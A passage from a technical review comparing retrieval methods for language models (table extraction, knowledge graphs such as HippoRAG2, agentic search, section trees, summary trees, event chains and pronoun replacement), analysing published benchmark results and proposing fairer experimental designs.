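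That comparison may understate how well recursive language models perform. On BrowseComp+, a set of research questions with 1,000 documents each, Joshi and colleagues report 80.00 for the GPT-5 version and 90.00 for SLIDERS. Zhang and colleagues report 91.3 for a recursive language model using the same pair of models on a test of the same size. They also report 94.0 for OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, when it was given the documents as a file. The two studies may have sampled different questions, but SLIDERS's lead on this set could disappear against a better-run baseline.

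### Other tests of tables on aggregation questions

Koshorek and colleagues at AI21 built a simpler system, S-RAG, for collections in which every document describes the same kind of thing, such as a hotel or a job applicant. A model designs one table from 12 documents and 10 sample questions, then fills in one row per document. To answer a question, a model translates it into SQL, using statistics about each column to help match the question's wording to the values in the table. For rare attributes missing from the table, a hybrid version uses SQL to narrow down the documents and plain retrieval to find the answer in them.

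In tests on FinanceBench and two new datasets, S-RAG substantially outperformed both plain retrieval and long-context reading. The baselines used o3, a stronger reasoning model than the GPT-4o that wrote S-RAG's answers, which makes the result more convincing. But one of the new datasets consists of 350 hotel pages that a model wrote from database records, so every page fits a table by design. The other covers 22 football World Cups, and o3 answered 71% of its questions correctly without seeing any documents. The long-context baseline was also weak on FinanceBench because it received at most the first 20,000 tokens of each filing, and the filings average about 110,000.

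*SRAG* (Shah, Ryali and Venkatesh, 2026), a different system with almost the same name, keeps the text and adds topics, triples and other tags to each chunk and each question before converting them to embeddings. This raised answer scores by 30% with GPT-5 as judge, and comparative questions were among those that improved most. Better tags make a search more likely to find the right chunks, but they don't remove the limit on how many chunks fit in the prompt, and the model still has to do its own counting.

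### Whether stronger readers close the gap

Most of SLIDERS's results compare it with GPT-4.1, from April 2025. Two comparisons use newer models, Qwen3.5 122B (February 2026) and GPT-5. But Qwen3.5 scored well below GPT-4.1 when reading the Oolong texts directly, at 24.89 against 45.56. Joshi and colleagues report that SLIDERS scored 71.5 and GPT-5 scored 66.2 on MedEvidence, a set of questions drawn from 100 medical reviews with up to 62,000 tokens of text each. The newest models in Bertsch and colleagues' Oolong results are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025. None of these results shows how well the best models of late 2026 can count.

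A useful test would have one current model answer questions about the same documents in four ways: by reading the text directly, writing programs over the text, reading a table it had extracted, and querying that table. The model should be the same throughout because a model that reads better also extracts better. Comparing a new reader with SLIDERS's old GPT-4.1 pipeline wouldn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the newer model. The collections should range from about 10 documents to 1,000, so that some fit easily in the context window and some don't. People who have read the documents but not seen any table should write several hundred questions. The results should separate wrong answers from refusals and from cases where the model ran out of tokens, since refusals and those cases made up much of the failure on Oolong.

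If direct reading worked as well as a database on the small collections, the database would be hard to justify there except for its lower cost and its record of sources. If the model did as well by writing programs to process the raw text, the benefit would come from having code do the counting, and a fixed schema would be unnecessary. Better reading alone can't be enough on the largest collections, because something still has to select which text the model reads.

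## Path questions: explicit graphs against repeated search and stronger models

Selecting the right text is hardest when the question gives no hint of what that text is about. *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "What county is Erik Hort's birthplace a part of?" One passage in the paper's collection gives the soccer player's birthplace as Montebello, New York. Another puts Montebello in Rockland County but doesn't mention Hort. NV-Embed-v2, a strong embedding model, ranked the passage about Hort first, but its second and third results were about Horton Park in Minnesota and the English county of Hertfordshire rather than Montebello.

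The embedding model missed the Montebello passage because it processes each passage separately. Hort's connection to the village is in a different passage, so it doesn't affect the Montebello passage's embedding. The question and the passage share little except the word "county", which also appears in passages about every other county. Fetching more chunks might eventually bring in Montebello, along with many irrelevant places.

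A knowledge graph can supply the missing link. The triple (Erik Hort, born in, Montebello) connects the name in the question to the name of the village, which then leads to the passage about the village.

### How HippoRAG2 follows links

HippoRAG2, built by Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, uses a language model to extract triples from each passage. The system also links nodes with very similar embeddings, so "Mara Lind" and "Lind" would probably be linked. Each passage has its own node, linked to all the phrases extracted from it.

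For each question, HippoRAG2 finds the five triples closest to it in meaning, and a language model discards any that look irrelevant. The phrases in the remaining triples become starting points for a search of the graph. For the question about Hort, these were Montebello, Erik Hort and New York. Every passage is also a starting point, but its similarity to the question counts for a twentieth as much. If the model discards all the triples, HippoRAG2 uses plain retrieval instead.

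The search uses Personalized PageRank, a variant of the algorithm behind Google's original web search. *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) describes a node's score as the long-run probability that a random walk will be there, if the walk regularly restarts from a chosen place. The standard formula is

r<sub>t+1</sub> = d W r<sub>t</sub> + (1 − d) s.

Here r<sub>t</sub> holds every node's score after t steps, and s holds the starting points and their shares. W divides each node's score among its neighbours. The damping factor d is the chance that the walk follows a link instead of restarting, and HippoRAG2 sets it to 0.5.

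For example, a user might ask, "What links Alder to Cedar?" In a simplified graph of the three notes, note 1 is linked to Alder, note 2 to Alder, Birch and Mara Lind, and note 3 to Cedar and Birch. The triples connect Lind to Alder, Lind to Birch, and Cedar to Birch. Here, extraction failed to identify who "she" is in note 3, so nothing connects Lind directly to Cedar. The walk starts from Alder and Cedar, each with half of the total score.

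In the first step, the damping factor halves Alder's 0.5 and the result is split equally among its three neighbours, so note 1, note 2 and Lind each receive 0.083. Cedar has only two neighbours, so Birch and note 3 receive 0.125 each. The restart gives 0.25 to both Alder and Cedar. In the second step, note 1 receives 0.0417, only from Alder. Note 2 receives 0.0417 from Alder, 0.0156 from Birch and 0.0139 from Lind, for a total of 0.0712.

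| Node | Start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.319 | 0.301 |
| Cedar | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.297 | 0.287 |
| Birch | 0 | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.119 |
| Mara Lind | 0 | 0.083 | 0.071 | 0.078 |
| Note 1 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.050 |
| Note 2 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.071 | 0.078 |
| Note 3 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.078 | 0.087 |

A system that fetches two notes would take notes 3 and 2, which together answer the question. Note 2 ranks above note 1 because the walk reaches it from both ends. The model then reads the original notes, so it can work out that "she" is Lind, even though the extraction step couldn't.

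Note 2's lead is fragile, though. If the graph also has nodes for the three earnings figures, the final scores are 0.052 for note 2 and 0.048 for note 1, because both of Alder's figures connect back to note 1. HippoRAG2's own choice of starting points should help, because if it matched the question to (Mara Lind, left, Alder), the walk would also start from Lind.

### What the graph adds when the documents are the same

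Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues compared HippoRAG2 with plain retrieval over the same passages, using 1,000 questions from each set. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answers. These are the F1 scores:

| Method | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval, GTR (older embedding model) | 34.6 | 52.8 | 62.8 | 59.9 |
| Plain retrieval, NV-Embed-v2 | 45.7 | 61.5 | 75.3 | 61.9 |
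| HippoRAG, NV-Embed-v2 | 35.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 | 55.3 |
| HippoRAG2, NV-Embed-v2 | 48.6 | 71.0 | 75.5 | 63.3 |

HippoRAG2 beat the best plain retrieval by 9.5 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 2.9 on MuSiQue and 0.2 on HotpotQA. The largest gain was on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions Ho and colleagues generated from knowledge-graph triples. MuSiQue is a better test of following links, and on it a better embedding model helped far more than a graph did. Replacing GTR with NV-Embed-v2 raised the plain-retrieval score by 11.1 points. When both used NV-Embed-v2, the original HippoRAG scored well below plain retrieval on MuSiQue.

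The paper's abstract reports a 7% gain on questions like these, which matches the average gain in recall over the top five results. Average F1 on the three sets of path and comparison questions rose by 4.2 points.

Much of HippoRAG2's success depends on having the passages in the graph. Without passage nodes, its recall on MuSiQue fell from 74.7% to 63.7%, below the 69.7% for plain retrieval. The graph of extracted phrases alone therefore found fewer of the right passages than the passages' embeddings did, and combining the two worked better than either.

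Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues also examined 100 questions for which HippoRAG2 had missed at least one necessary passage. In only 2% of them, the nodes next to the starting points contained no phrase from those passages. This suggests that extraction wasn't the main problem, although the check is lenient because one phrase is enough to pass it. In 26%, none of the starting phrases came from the right passages after the model had discarded triples. In 50%, at least half of the starting phrases were right, but the walk still failed to retrieve all the necessary passages. Three-quarters of the failures were on questions with three or four steps.

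### GraphRAG-Bench: harder questions, written from graphs

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When to Use Graphs in RAG* that question sets like HotpotQA are too simple to show what graphs can do. Their benchmark, GraphRAG-Bench, has 4,076 questions about little-known pre-20th-century novels and about cancer treatment guidelines. The "complex reasoning" questions require several connected facts. One asks how a character's agreement with another relates to the perception of England's rulers, which is a much looser kind of path than the one to Hort's birthplace.

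The accuracy scores below are for GPT-4o-mini. Three-quarters of each score comes from checking the statements in the answer, and the rest from the answer's similarity in meaning to the reference answer. The last column gives the average prompt length in tokens for the novels. The plain-retrieval row includes a reranker.

| Method | Novels, facts | Novels, reasoning | Medical, facts | Medical, reasoning | Prompt tokens |
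|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 60.92 | 42.93 | 64.73 | 58.64 | 879 |
| HippoRAG2 | 60.14 | 53.38 | 66.28 | 61.98 | 1,008 |
| LightRAG | 58.62 | 49.07 | 63.32 | 61.32 | 100,832 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 49.29 | 50.93 | 38.63 | 47.04 | 38,707 |
| GraphRAG, global search | 36.92 | 43.17 | 16.42 | 15.61 | 331,375 |
| HippoRAG | 52.93 | 38.52 | 56.14 | 55.87 | 7,208 |
| RAPTOR | 49.25 | 38.59 | 54.07 | 53.20 | 3,441 |

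HippoRAG2 led plain retrieval by more than 10 points on reasoning about the novels and by about 3 on the medical guidelines, but was slightly behind on facts from the novels. Its prompts were only about 130 tokens longer, so extra text can't explain its lead, whereas it explained most of local search's lead in Han and colleagues' study. The prompt sizes for LightRAG and global search are less certain, because the paper's text puts them at about 10,000 and up to 40,000 tokens, far below the figures in its table. Global search used long prompts by either count, and it did very badly on the medical questions.

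The questions, however, favour graphs. Xiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 extract a graph from each text, then generated questions from chains of triples in it. The prompt for reasoning questions about the novels asked for at least three triples each, preferably some distance apart in the chain. A system that extracts similar triples therefore has an advantage, as it does on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Advanced models and people checked that the text supported the evidence, which removes false facts but doesn't make the questions typical of what a reader would ask.

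The medical results are also hard to explain by better retrieval. On the reasoning questions, HippoRAG2 found less of the necessary evidence than plain retrieval (77% against 86%), yet its answers scored higher for accuracy. They also matched the wording of the reference answers more closely, with a word-matching score of 36.97 against 15.57. Perhaps they were shorter and so lost fewer accuracy points for extra statements.

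Xiang and colleagues report that plain retrieval gets worse as the collection grows, with reasoning accuracy on the novels falling from 58.64 with one book to 43.20 with the full set. But the one-book scores look like a copying mistake, because all four are identical to the plain-retrieval scores for the medical guidelines. Their main table gives 42.93 for the novels. If that is the right figure for one book, plain retrieval showed no overall decline as the collection grew to 20 times the size, scoring 42.93, 41.33 and 43.20.

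A stronger answering model didn't remove the graph's advantage in this benchmark. When Qwen2.5 models answered using the same medical graph, HippoRAG2 led on reasoning by 5.9 points with the 3-billion-parameter model, 10.7 with the 7-billion model and 6.6 with the 14-billion model.

### Searching again instead of building a graph

A model can also follow a path by searching more than once. For the question about Hort, it could look up Hort, read that he came from Montebello, and then look up Montebello. The second query contains the missing word, so ordinary similarity search works. In agentic search, the model repeats this for as many rounds as it needs, choosing each query based on what it has already found.

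*HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) compared an explicit graph with repeated search on the same passages, using the same embedding model, ColBERTv2. The repeated search was IRCoT, an early method that alternates between retrieving passages and writing the next step of reasoning. The table gives recall in the top five results.

| Method | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
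|---|---|---|---|
| One plain search | 49.2 | 68.2 | 79.3 |
| One graph search (HippoRAG) | 51.9 | 89.1 | 77.7 |
| Repeated plain search | 53.7 | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| Repeated graph search | 57.6 | 93.9 | 83.0 |

Repeated plain search beat a single graph search on MuSiQue and HotpotQA but did much worse on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Combining the two was best on all three. Adding the graph to repeated search gained 3.9 points on MuSiQue but only 1 point on HotpotQA. Answering a question with a single graph search was also at least ten times cheaper and 6 to 13 times faster than with repeated search, not counting the cost of building the graph. Building this kind of graph is inexpensive, at under $2 for 11,656 passages with GPT-4o-mini, according to Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues' 2025 paper.

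Some questions are harder to split into searches. The 2024 paper gives the example of finding a Stanford professor who does Alzheimer's research when no single passage mentions both facts. Thousands of people may match each half, and a search for either half doesn't show which of them to look up next. An agent could collect both lists of people and compare them in code, but that would take many searches. A walk that starts from both Stanford and Alzheimer's gives a high score to a node near both. "What links Alder to Cedar?" also has two known ends and an unknown middle, although three notes are few enough to read in full. The paper illustrates the walk's advantage with a case study, so it's less certain than the results in the table.

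### RAGSearch and its uneven comparison

RAGSearch, a benchmark from April 2026, is the most direct recent test of whether search agents make graphs unnecessary. In *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?*, Fan, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave several agents either plain retrieval or one of five graph-based systems. One agent, Search-o1, decides when to search as it reasons. Another, GraphSearch, splits the question into parts, searches for each, and searches again if the evidence is insufficient. The other two, Search-R1 for plain retrieval and Graph-R1 for graphs, learned to search through reinforcement learning.

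An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. The table shows the percentage of questions Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly with plain retrieval and with the best of the five graphs.

| Search method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 19.00 → 46.70 | 35.53 → 62.56 | 20.99 → 47.95 | 27.2 |
| Search-o1 | 33.76 → 42.75 | 29.64 → 65.56 | 12.62 → 32.44 | 21.6 |
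| GraphSearch | 38.22 → 58.64 | 47.43 → 79.88 | 13.33 → 55.26 | 31.6 |
| Trained agents | 35.76 → 53.42 | 33.56 → 66.25 | 14.42 → 40.82 | 25.6 |

The paper reports that the average gap between graphs and plain retrieval fell from 27.23 points with one search to 26.59 across Search-o1 and GraphSearch, two agents that had no special training. With GraphSearch alone, the gap grew to 31.6 points, because it helped the graphs more than it helped plain retrieval. On lookup questions, the best graph led by only 0.47 points with one search and by about 2.4 on average with the agents.

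These results are not strong evidence for graphs, because the two methods searched different documents. Plain retrieval had to find the right passages among millions in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Fan and colleagues built the graphs from the context supplied with each question, which in question sets of this kind is a much smaller collection chosen to include the necessary passages. Some of those passages might be missing from the 2018 copy or worded differently there. The reported gaps therefore combine the effect of the graph with the effect of an easier search.

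The size of the gaps suggests that the easier search matters a great deal. With one search, the best graph led by 27.7 points on HotpotQA. HippoRAG2 led by 3 points when Han and colleagues held the documents fixed, and by 0.2 in its developers' own test. The models and scores differ between the studies, but those differences alone seem unlikely to turn a gap of 3 points or less into one of almost 28. One result fits this explanation less well. With Search-o1, plain retrieval and HippoRAG2 had almost the same recall on HotpotQA (79.4% and 80.3%), yet HippoRAG2's answers were almost 9 points more accurate. The two recall figures come from different collections, so it isn't clear how comparable they are.

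Reporting the best of five graphs is a smaller problem. Picking the graph after the scores are known can favor graph methods, but choosing HippoRAG2 in advance would have given nearly the same results. It scored highest on all three datasets with Search-o1 and on two of the three with GraphSearch, and on the third it was only 0.16 points behind RAPTOR. The choice of graph still matters, because with Search-o1 on HotpotQA, both RAPTOR and Microsoft's GraphRAG scored lower than plain retrieval.

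The scoring method also rewards long answers, which have more chances to contain the right words. GraphSearch with plain retrieval got 38% of HotpotQA questions right by this measure, but its F1 was 6, so its answers must have been very wordy. By F1, the graph's lead with one search was roughly half as large, at 13.6 points on HotpotQA and 12.1 on MuSiQue. With Search-o1, the lead fell to 2.5 points on HotpotQA but rose to 19.6 on MuSiQue.

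### Do larger models need the graph less?

Fan and colleagues conclude that larger models narrow the gap. With trained agents, it fell from 14.70 points to 9.75 when they replaced a 3B model with a 7B one. With Search-o1, it fell from 7.80 to 7.19 between 7B and 32B. But these averages include two sets of lookup questions, Natural Questions and PopQA. Here is the same comparison with the two kinds of question separated:

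| Change in model | Gap on HotpotQA and MuSiQue | Gap on lookup questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agents, 3B to 7B | 22.9 → 20.1 | 6.5 → −0.6 |
| Search-o1, 7B to 32B | 14.4 → 14.8 | 1.2 → −0.4 |

Most of the narrowing happened on lookup, where the larger models did slightly better without a graph. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the gap shrank a little for the trained agents and not at all for Search-o1. This doesn't show that path questions will always need a graph, because the systems with and without one still searched different documents. A larger model may write better queries but still can't find a passage that isn't in its collection.

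All of these models are also far weaker than current ones. OpenAI's 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 91.5% on BrowseComp, whose questions require persistent searching for obscure facts on the web, and that Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8%. Agents can evidently find facts through long searches of documents that nobody has turned into a graph. The low scores for plain retrieval in RAGSearch, such as 13% on MuSiQue, are therefore a poor guide to what agents can do now, though the BrowseComp results don't show what a graph would add.

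### Following links in a graph that already exists

A model could be good at building a graph from text but poor at following its links, or the reverse. Tests of link-following give the model a finished graph, so errors in building the graph can't affect the result.

OpenAI's Graphwalks does this with long lists of links. One of its tasks is breadth-first search, which spreads outward from a starting node one link at a time. In the simplified graph of the notes, a search from Alder reaches Lind after one link, Birch after two and Cedar after three, not counting the notes themselves. The score is F1 over the set of nodes in the answer, so a model loses marks for missing nodes and for extra ones.

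Performance on shorter graphs improved quickly. For graphs under 128,000 tokens, AI Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores of 77.3% for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025), 78.3% for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 93% for GPT-5.4 (March 2026). Longer graphs were still difficult in the first half of 2026. On *Graphwalks BFS >128k*, LLM Stats lists scores of 80.0% for Claude Mythos Preview, 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 45.4% for GPT-5.5.

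The newest models probably do better, since they handle long inputs much better in general. In a test of finding one of eight similar items in up to a million tokens of text, OpenAI reports 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 73.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But this test is closer to lookup than to following links, and the announcement's long-context results don't include Graphwalks.

A program can follow a path of any length through a graph without mistakes, so there is little reason to have a model do it unaided. An abstract on the website Wizwand describes GraphWalk, which gives models tools for stepping through a graph. The test graphs were artificial and had random labels, so the models couldn't rely on facts they already knew. Every model family tested did substantially better with the tools than with the whole graph in its prompt.

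The Graphwalks scores suggest that following links in a graph of moderate length is no longer the weakness it was for GPT-4 in Dai and colleagues' experiment. They don't show whether a model can recognise links in ordinary prose, where it has to read "she became Cedar's chair" as a link from Mara Lind to Cedar.

### What a fair test would hold constant

Plain retrieval and the graph should draw on the same passages and use the same embedding model, with the same limit on how much text reaches the answering model. The same model should write all the answers using the same prompt, and the researchers should choose a single graph system before seeing any results.

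Each side should then run twice, once with a single search and once with an agent that has a fixed budget of searches and tokens. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues' 2024 comparison came close to this design, but it used GPT-3.5 and an early form of repeated search. Repeating it with a current model would show whether the graph still has its 3.9-point advantage in recall on MuSiQue. If the documents fit in the context window, the test should also include a model that reads them all.

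People who have read the documents but haven't seen a graph of them should write the questions. The questions should include paths of two, three and four steps. The results should separate questions that a reader can answer one step at a time, like the one about Hort, from those that give both ends of a path and ask for the middle, like the one about the Stanford professor. Agents will probably do well on the first kind. A graph is most likely to remain useful for the second kind, but most existing question sets contain few examples of it.

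Repeating the test with a hand-checked graph would help show whether errors come from building the graph or searching it. A sharp improvement in answers would mean that extraction was the obstacle, while little improvement would place the fault in the search, as seemed to be the case in most of HippoRAG2's failures.

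## Lookup in long documents: section trees, event chains and resolved references

A lookup question can be answered from one passage, which suits plain retrieval. In the comparison by Han and colleagues, plain retrieval beat every graph and tree on Natural Questions. But some passages are hard to find. Alder's restatement might be in a footnote on page 212 of an annual report. A user might ask what happened to Birch after Alder restated its earnings, when the answer is in note 3, which doesn't mention Alder. Or a user might ask about Mara Lind's new job, when the only sentence about it calls her "she". Section trees are meant to solve the first problem, event chains the second, and replacing pronouns with names the third.

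### Trees that follow a document's headings

*PDFTriage* (Saad-Falcon, Barrow and colleagues, 2024) let models fetch material by its place in a document as well as by its content, much as people use a table of contents to find things in a long report. Most earlier systems treated a PDF as plain text, which made it hard to answer a question about "the table on page 7". PDFTriage came with a test set of more than 900 human-written questions about 80 documents. The models used in the work had context windows too small for many documents, which is less of a problem now.

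BookRAG (Wang, Zhou and Fang, 2026) is a newer system for handbooks, manuals and other documents with chapters and sections. It uses layout software to divide each page into blocks, such as titles, paragraphs, tables and images. The software often mistakes captions and table headers for section headings, so a language model checks each supposed title, using its wording, font size and page number. Font size alone would be misleading, since in one example the label "MOE Layer" is in larger type than the real headings, "Method" and "Experiment". After this check, the system places every other block under the nearest suitable heading before it.

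BookRAG also extracts a graph of entities and records which blocks each entity came from. For a lookup question, it finds the entities in the question and searches only the sections that mention them. In a sample prompt with a question about a car, this reduced the search from 125 blocks to 27. BookRAG then gives each remaining block one score from a PageRank walk through the graph and another for the relevance of its text. It keeps every block that no other block beats on both scores. If three blocks scored (0.6, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.4), it would keep the first two and drop the third.

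The table gives exact match for MMLongBench (reports, guidebooks and similar documents, averaging 42 pages) and M3DocVQA (Wikipedia pages), and accuracy for Qasper (research papers). All systems used the same 8B language model.

| Method | MMLongBench | M3DocVQA | Qasper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 16.5 | 36.5 | 40.6 |
| Plain retrieval with chunks that follow the layout | 18.1 | 36.9 | 40.7 |
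| Model navigates the heading tree | 12.7 | 33.3 | 27.3 |
| RAPTOR | 21.3 | 34.3 | 39.4 |
| DocETL | 27.5 | 40.9 | 42.3 |
| BookRAG | 43.8 | 61.0 | 55.2 |

BookRAG beat the other methods by a wide margin, but a model that only navigated the heading tree did worse than plain retrieval on all three sets. Headings such as "Results" or "Other matters" reveal little about what is under them, and a wrong choice near the top of the tree can rule out the section that contains the answer. If a model follows one branch and chooses correctly 90% of the time at each of four levels, it reaches the right section 66% of the time. A stronger model would probably choose better, but it would still have only the headings to guide it.

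Removing parts of BookRAG shows how little of its lead depends on the tree alone.

| Version of BookRAG | MMLongBench | Qasper |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 43.8 | 55.2 |
| Searches all blocks without first selecting sections | 42.5 | 52.5 |
| Merges entities only if their names are identical | 40.1 | 48.9 |
| Uses the same plan for every question | 30.8 | 40.9 |
| Has the tree and graph but uses a simple similarity search | 21.1 | 41.3 |

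Selecting sections first added only 1.3 points on MMLongBench and 2.7 on Qasper. Its main benefit was lower token use, which fell by more than half on Qasper. With a simple similarity search, the tree and graph together beat layout-based plain retrieval by 3 points on MMLongBench and by less than a point on Qasper.

Planning made a much bigger difference, but perhaps not on lookup questions. BookRAG sorts questions into three types and uses a different procedure for each. One type requires filtering and counting, as in "How many figures related to IFT are in Section 4?" Wang and colleagues added 125 questions of this type to each set, just under a fifth of the total. If the fixed plan got most of these wrong, they could explain nearly all of the 13- or 14-point drop. They could also explain BookRAG's whole lead over plain retrieval on Qasper, though not on the other two sets.

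The selection of documents favoured BookRAG too, because its developers left out slide decks and other files without a clear hierarchy. On MMLongBench, where documents average 26 images, BookRAG also used a vision model to read the images, while plain retrieval used only text. Building BookRAG's index for the 85 documents in that set took about 40 hours, or 28 minutes per document.

### Trees made of summaries

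RAPTOR builds its tree of summaries by grouping similar chunks rather than by following headings, so two passages about earnings can end up together even if they are 100 pages apart. It usually searches every level of the tree at once and returns the chunks and summaries closest to the question.

In lookup, a summary may match the question better than the passage with the answer. A summary of the three notes might read, "Alder and Birch each earned about $4 million in 2024, and Cedar later bought Birch." This closely matches a question about Alder's 2024 earnings, but it leaves out both exact figures and the restatement. Note 1 is still at the bottom of the tree, but the search may return the summary instead. Summaries higher in the tree are riskier because each round of summarising loses more detail.

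Xiang and colleagues found that plain retrieval, even without a reranker, beat RAPTOR by about 9.5 points on factual questions about novels and medical guidelines. On the novels, RAPTOR retrieved about as much of the necessary evidence as plain retrieval without a reranker (62.1% against 61.4%) but was less accurate (49.3% against 58.8%), so missing facts don't seem to explain the gap. The material RAPTOR retrieved was less relevant on average (54% against 75%), so the summaries may have distracted the model.

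Summaries did better in tests by Han and colleagues. RAPTOR and plain retrieval tied overall on NovelQA, but RAPTOR scored higher on questions about details (57.7% to 55.3%), while plain retrieval scored higher on other questions that needed only one step (68.7% to 66.3%). On LongBench-v2, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, RAPTOR scored 41.2% and plain retrieval 37.5% on single long documents. That set has only about 500 questions across all its tasks, so the difference could be chance. Including the tokens used to build the tree, RAPTOR used 2.6 times as many tokens as plain retrieval on the benchmark.

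A model can also lose detail when it summarises its own work. OpenAI says its coding tool, Codex, used to summarise long sessions when the context window filled up, and each summary could leave out details such as why a fix had failed. An experimental version for GPT-6 Astra keeps notes and leaves the earlier text searchable. Like RAPTOR's tree, it keeps the original text available, though OpenAI doesn't give a score for this change alone.

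### Event chains

In an event chain, the entry for Alder's restatement would list "restated 2024 earnings" as the event, Alder as the participant and March 2025 as the time. The cause would be blank because the notes don't include one.

To find out what happened to Birch after Alder restated its earnings, a program looks up the date of the restatement, discards earlier events and takes the first remaining one that involves Birch. It returns Cedar's purchase in June 2025. A search for chunks similar to the question would probably put note 1 first. For a question about causes, the program follows the cause links back from an event, if extraction recorded them.

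Many texts don't date their events, so an extractor may record only that one event came before another. A program can then deduce the order of other pairs. For example, if Lind left Alder before joining Birch, and joined Birch before Cedar bought it, she left Alder before the purchase. In a chain of 100 events, 99 links are enough to order all 4,950 pairs. But if extraction misses the middle link, the program can't tell whether any of the first 50 events came before any of the last 50, which leaves 2,500 pairs unordered. If every event has a date instead, losing one date affects only the 99 pairs that include that event.

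The order in which a text mentions events can also be misleading. A novel may describe a character's childhood in its last chapter, and a news story usually starts with the latest development. In dialogue, someone may say "last Tuesday", which can't be matched to a date if the chunk doesn't include the date of the conversation. Extraction could replace the phrase with the actual date, making the event easier to find and sort. But if it calculated the wrong date, the mistake would look like a fact from the source.

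The evidence on questions about time is thin and mostly indirect. On LoCoMo, which asks about long conversation histories, Han and colleagues report scores on temporal questions of 0.176 for HippoRAG2, 0.164 for plain retrieval and 0.162 for RAPTOR. All three scores are low, and HippoRAG2 leads by only about one point out of 100. Graphs and trees had a much larger advantage on the temporal questions in MultiHop-RAG, but many of those have yes-or-no answers, which a model can get right by guessing. None of these systems builds an event chain. HippoRAG2 also gives the model the original chunks, so its scores can't show how much of the benefit comes from the structure and how much from the text.

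An experiment that isolated the chain would give the same model four versions of the evidence:

- the relevant passages;
- the same passages in date order, each with its date;
- the event chain alone;
- the event chain with the passages.

The dated passages are an important control. If they work as well as the event chain, the benefit comes from the dates, which a system could add to ordinary chunks without extracting events.

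### Near-identical passages in raw text

Sometimes only a passage's position in a sequence distinguishes it from similar passages. OpenAI's MRCR ("multi-round co-reference resolution") tests whether models can retrieve such passages, though it doesn't involve working out pronouns. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* page describes a long artificial conversation in which the user makes similar requests several times, and the model has to reproduce a particular response, such as the third of eight poems on the same subject.

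Plain retrieval is badly suited to this because all eight poems would match the question about equally well, and nothing in the third poem shows that it is the third. A model that reads the whole conversation can count the poems to find it.

Frontier models now do this almost perfectly. In September 2025, Mai and Attia (2025), in *HELM Long Context*, included MRCR in a Stanford leaderboard of five tests and said that recent models still had room to improve on many of them. GPT-5 leads the LLM Stats ranking for an easier version, with two similar items in up to 128,000 tokens, at 95.2%. A year later, OpenAI reported results with eight similar items:

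| Length of text | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000–512,000 tokens | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000–1 million tokens | 73.8% | 96.3% |

OpenAI's MRCR results show that GPT-6 Astra can usually find the right item among several similar ones without a tree or an event chain, as long as the document fits in its context window. This removes one reason for extraction, though OpenAI doesn't give scores for Claude or Gemini. For larger collections, storing a position number with each chunk would be simpler than extracting events.

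MRCR tests only the order in which items appear in the text, though, so a model could score 100% and still put the events of a novel's flashbacks in the wrong order. Each question also specifies which item to find, whereas a reader of note 3 has to work out who "she" is before knowing the passage is relevant.

### Replacing pronouns before the search

Cutting a document into chunks can separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. *Adaptive Chunking* (2026) proposes a score for how often this doesn't happen, called references completeness:

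RC = 1 − (broken pairs / all pairs).

A pair is a name and a pronoun that refers to it, and the pair is broken if a chunk boundary falls between them. Suppose the three notes form a single document and each note is a chunk. The pairs are Alder and "It", Birch and "Its", and Mara Lind and "she". Only the last is broken, so RC is 2/3, or 0.67. The score measures how often a problem could arise, but not how often it leads to a wrong answer, because the broken pair could be the only one that matters to the question.

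The usual fix is to have a model replace pronouns with names before the system indexes the text. Jang, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Ambiguity to Accuracy*, using GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the text and eight embedding models to search it. They measured search quality with nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents rank near the top. On three sets of reading questions, the score for the top result changed by between −0.006 and +0.014. The largest gain anywhere was 0.06, on a set of scientific papers. Every top-result score on that set is a multiple of 0.02, which suggests that it has 50 searches. If so, the gain came from three of them.

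Replacing pronouns should help most when a chunk boundary has separated a pronoun from the name it refers to, but this test leaves out that case. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each document separately, so it could only use names already in that document, which rules out cases like note 3. The small gains suggest only that replacing a pronoun helps little when the name is in the same passage.

Jang and colleagues also had seven small models answer questions using the original and rewritten passages. On yes-or-no questions, no model gained more than 0.3 points. The gains were larger on BELEBELE, which is multiple choice, and on SQuAD 2.0, which asks for short answers scored by F1.

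| Model | BELEBELE | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 → 83.9 | 64.4 → 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.3 → 91.3 | 55.8 → 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 78.0 → 85.8 | 29.7 → 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.2 → 90.2 | 39.8 → 79.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26.3 → 30.7 | 51.9 → 62.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54.1 → 54.7 | 76.5 → 84.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.0 → 85.1 | 40.8 → 44.0 |

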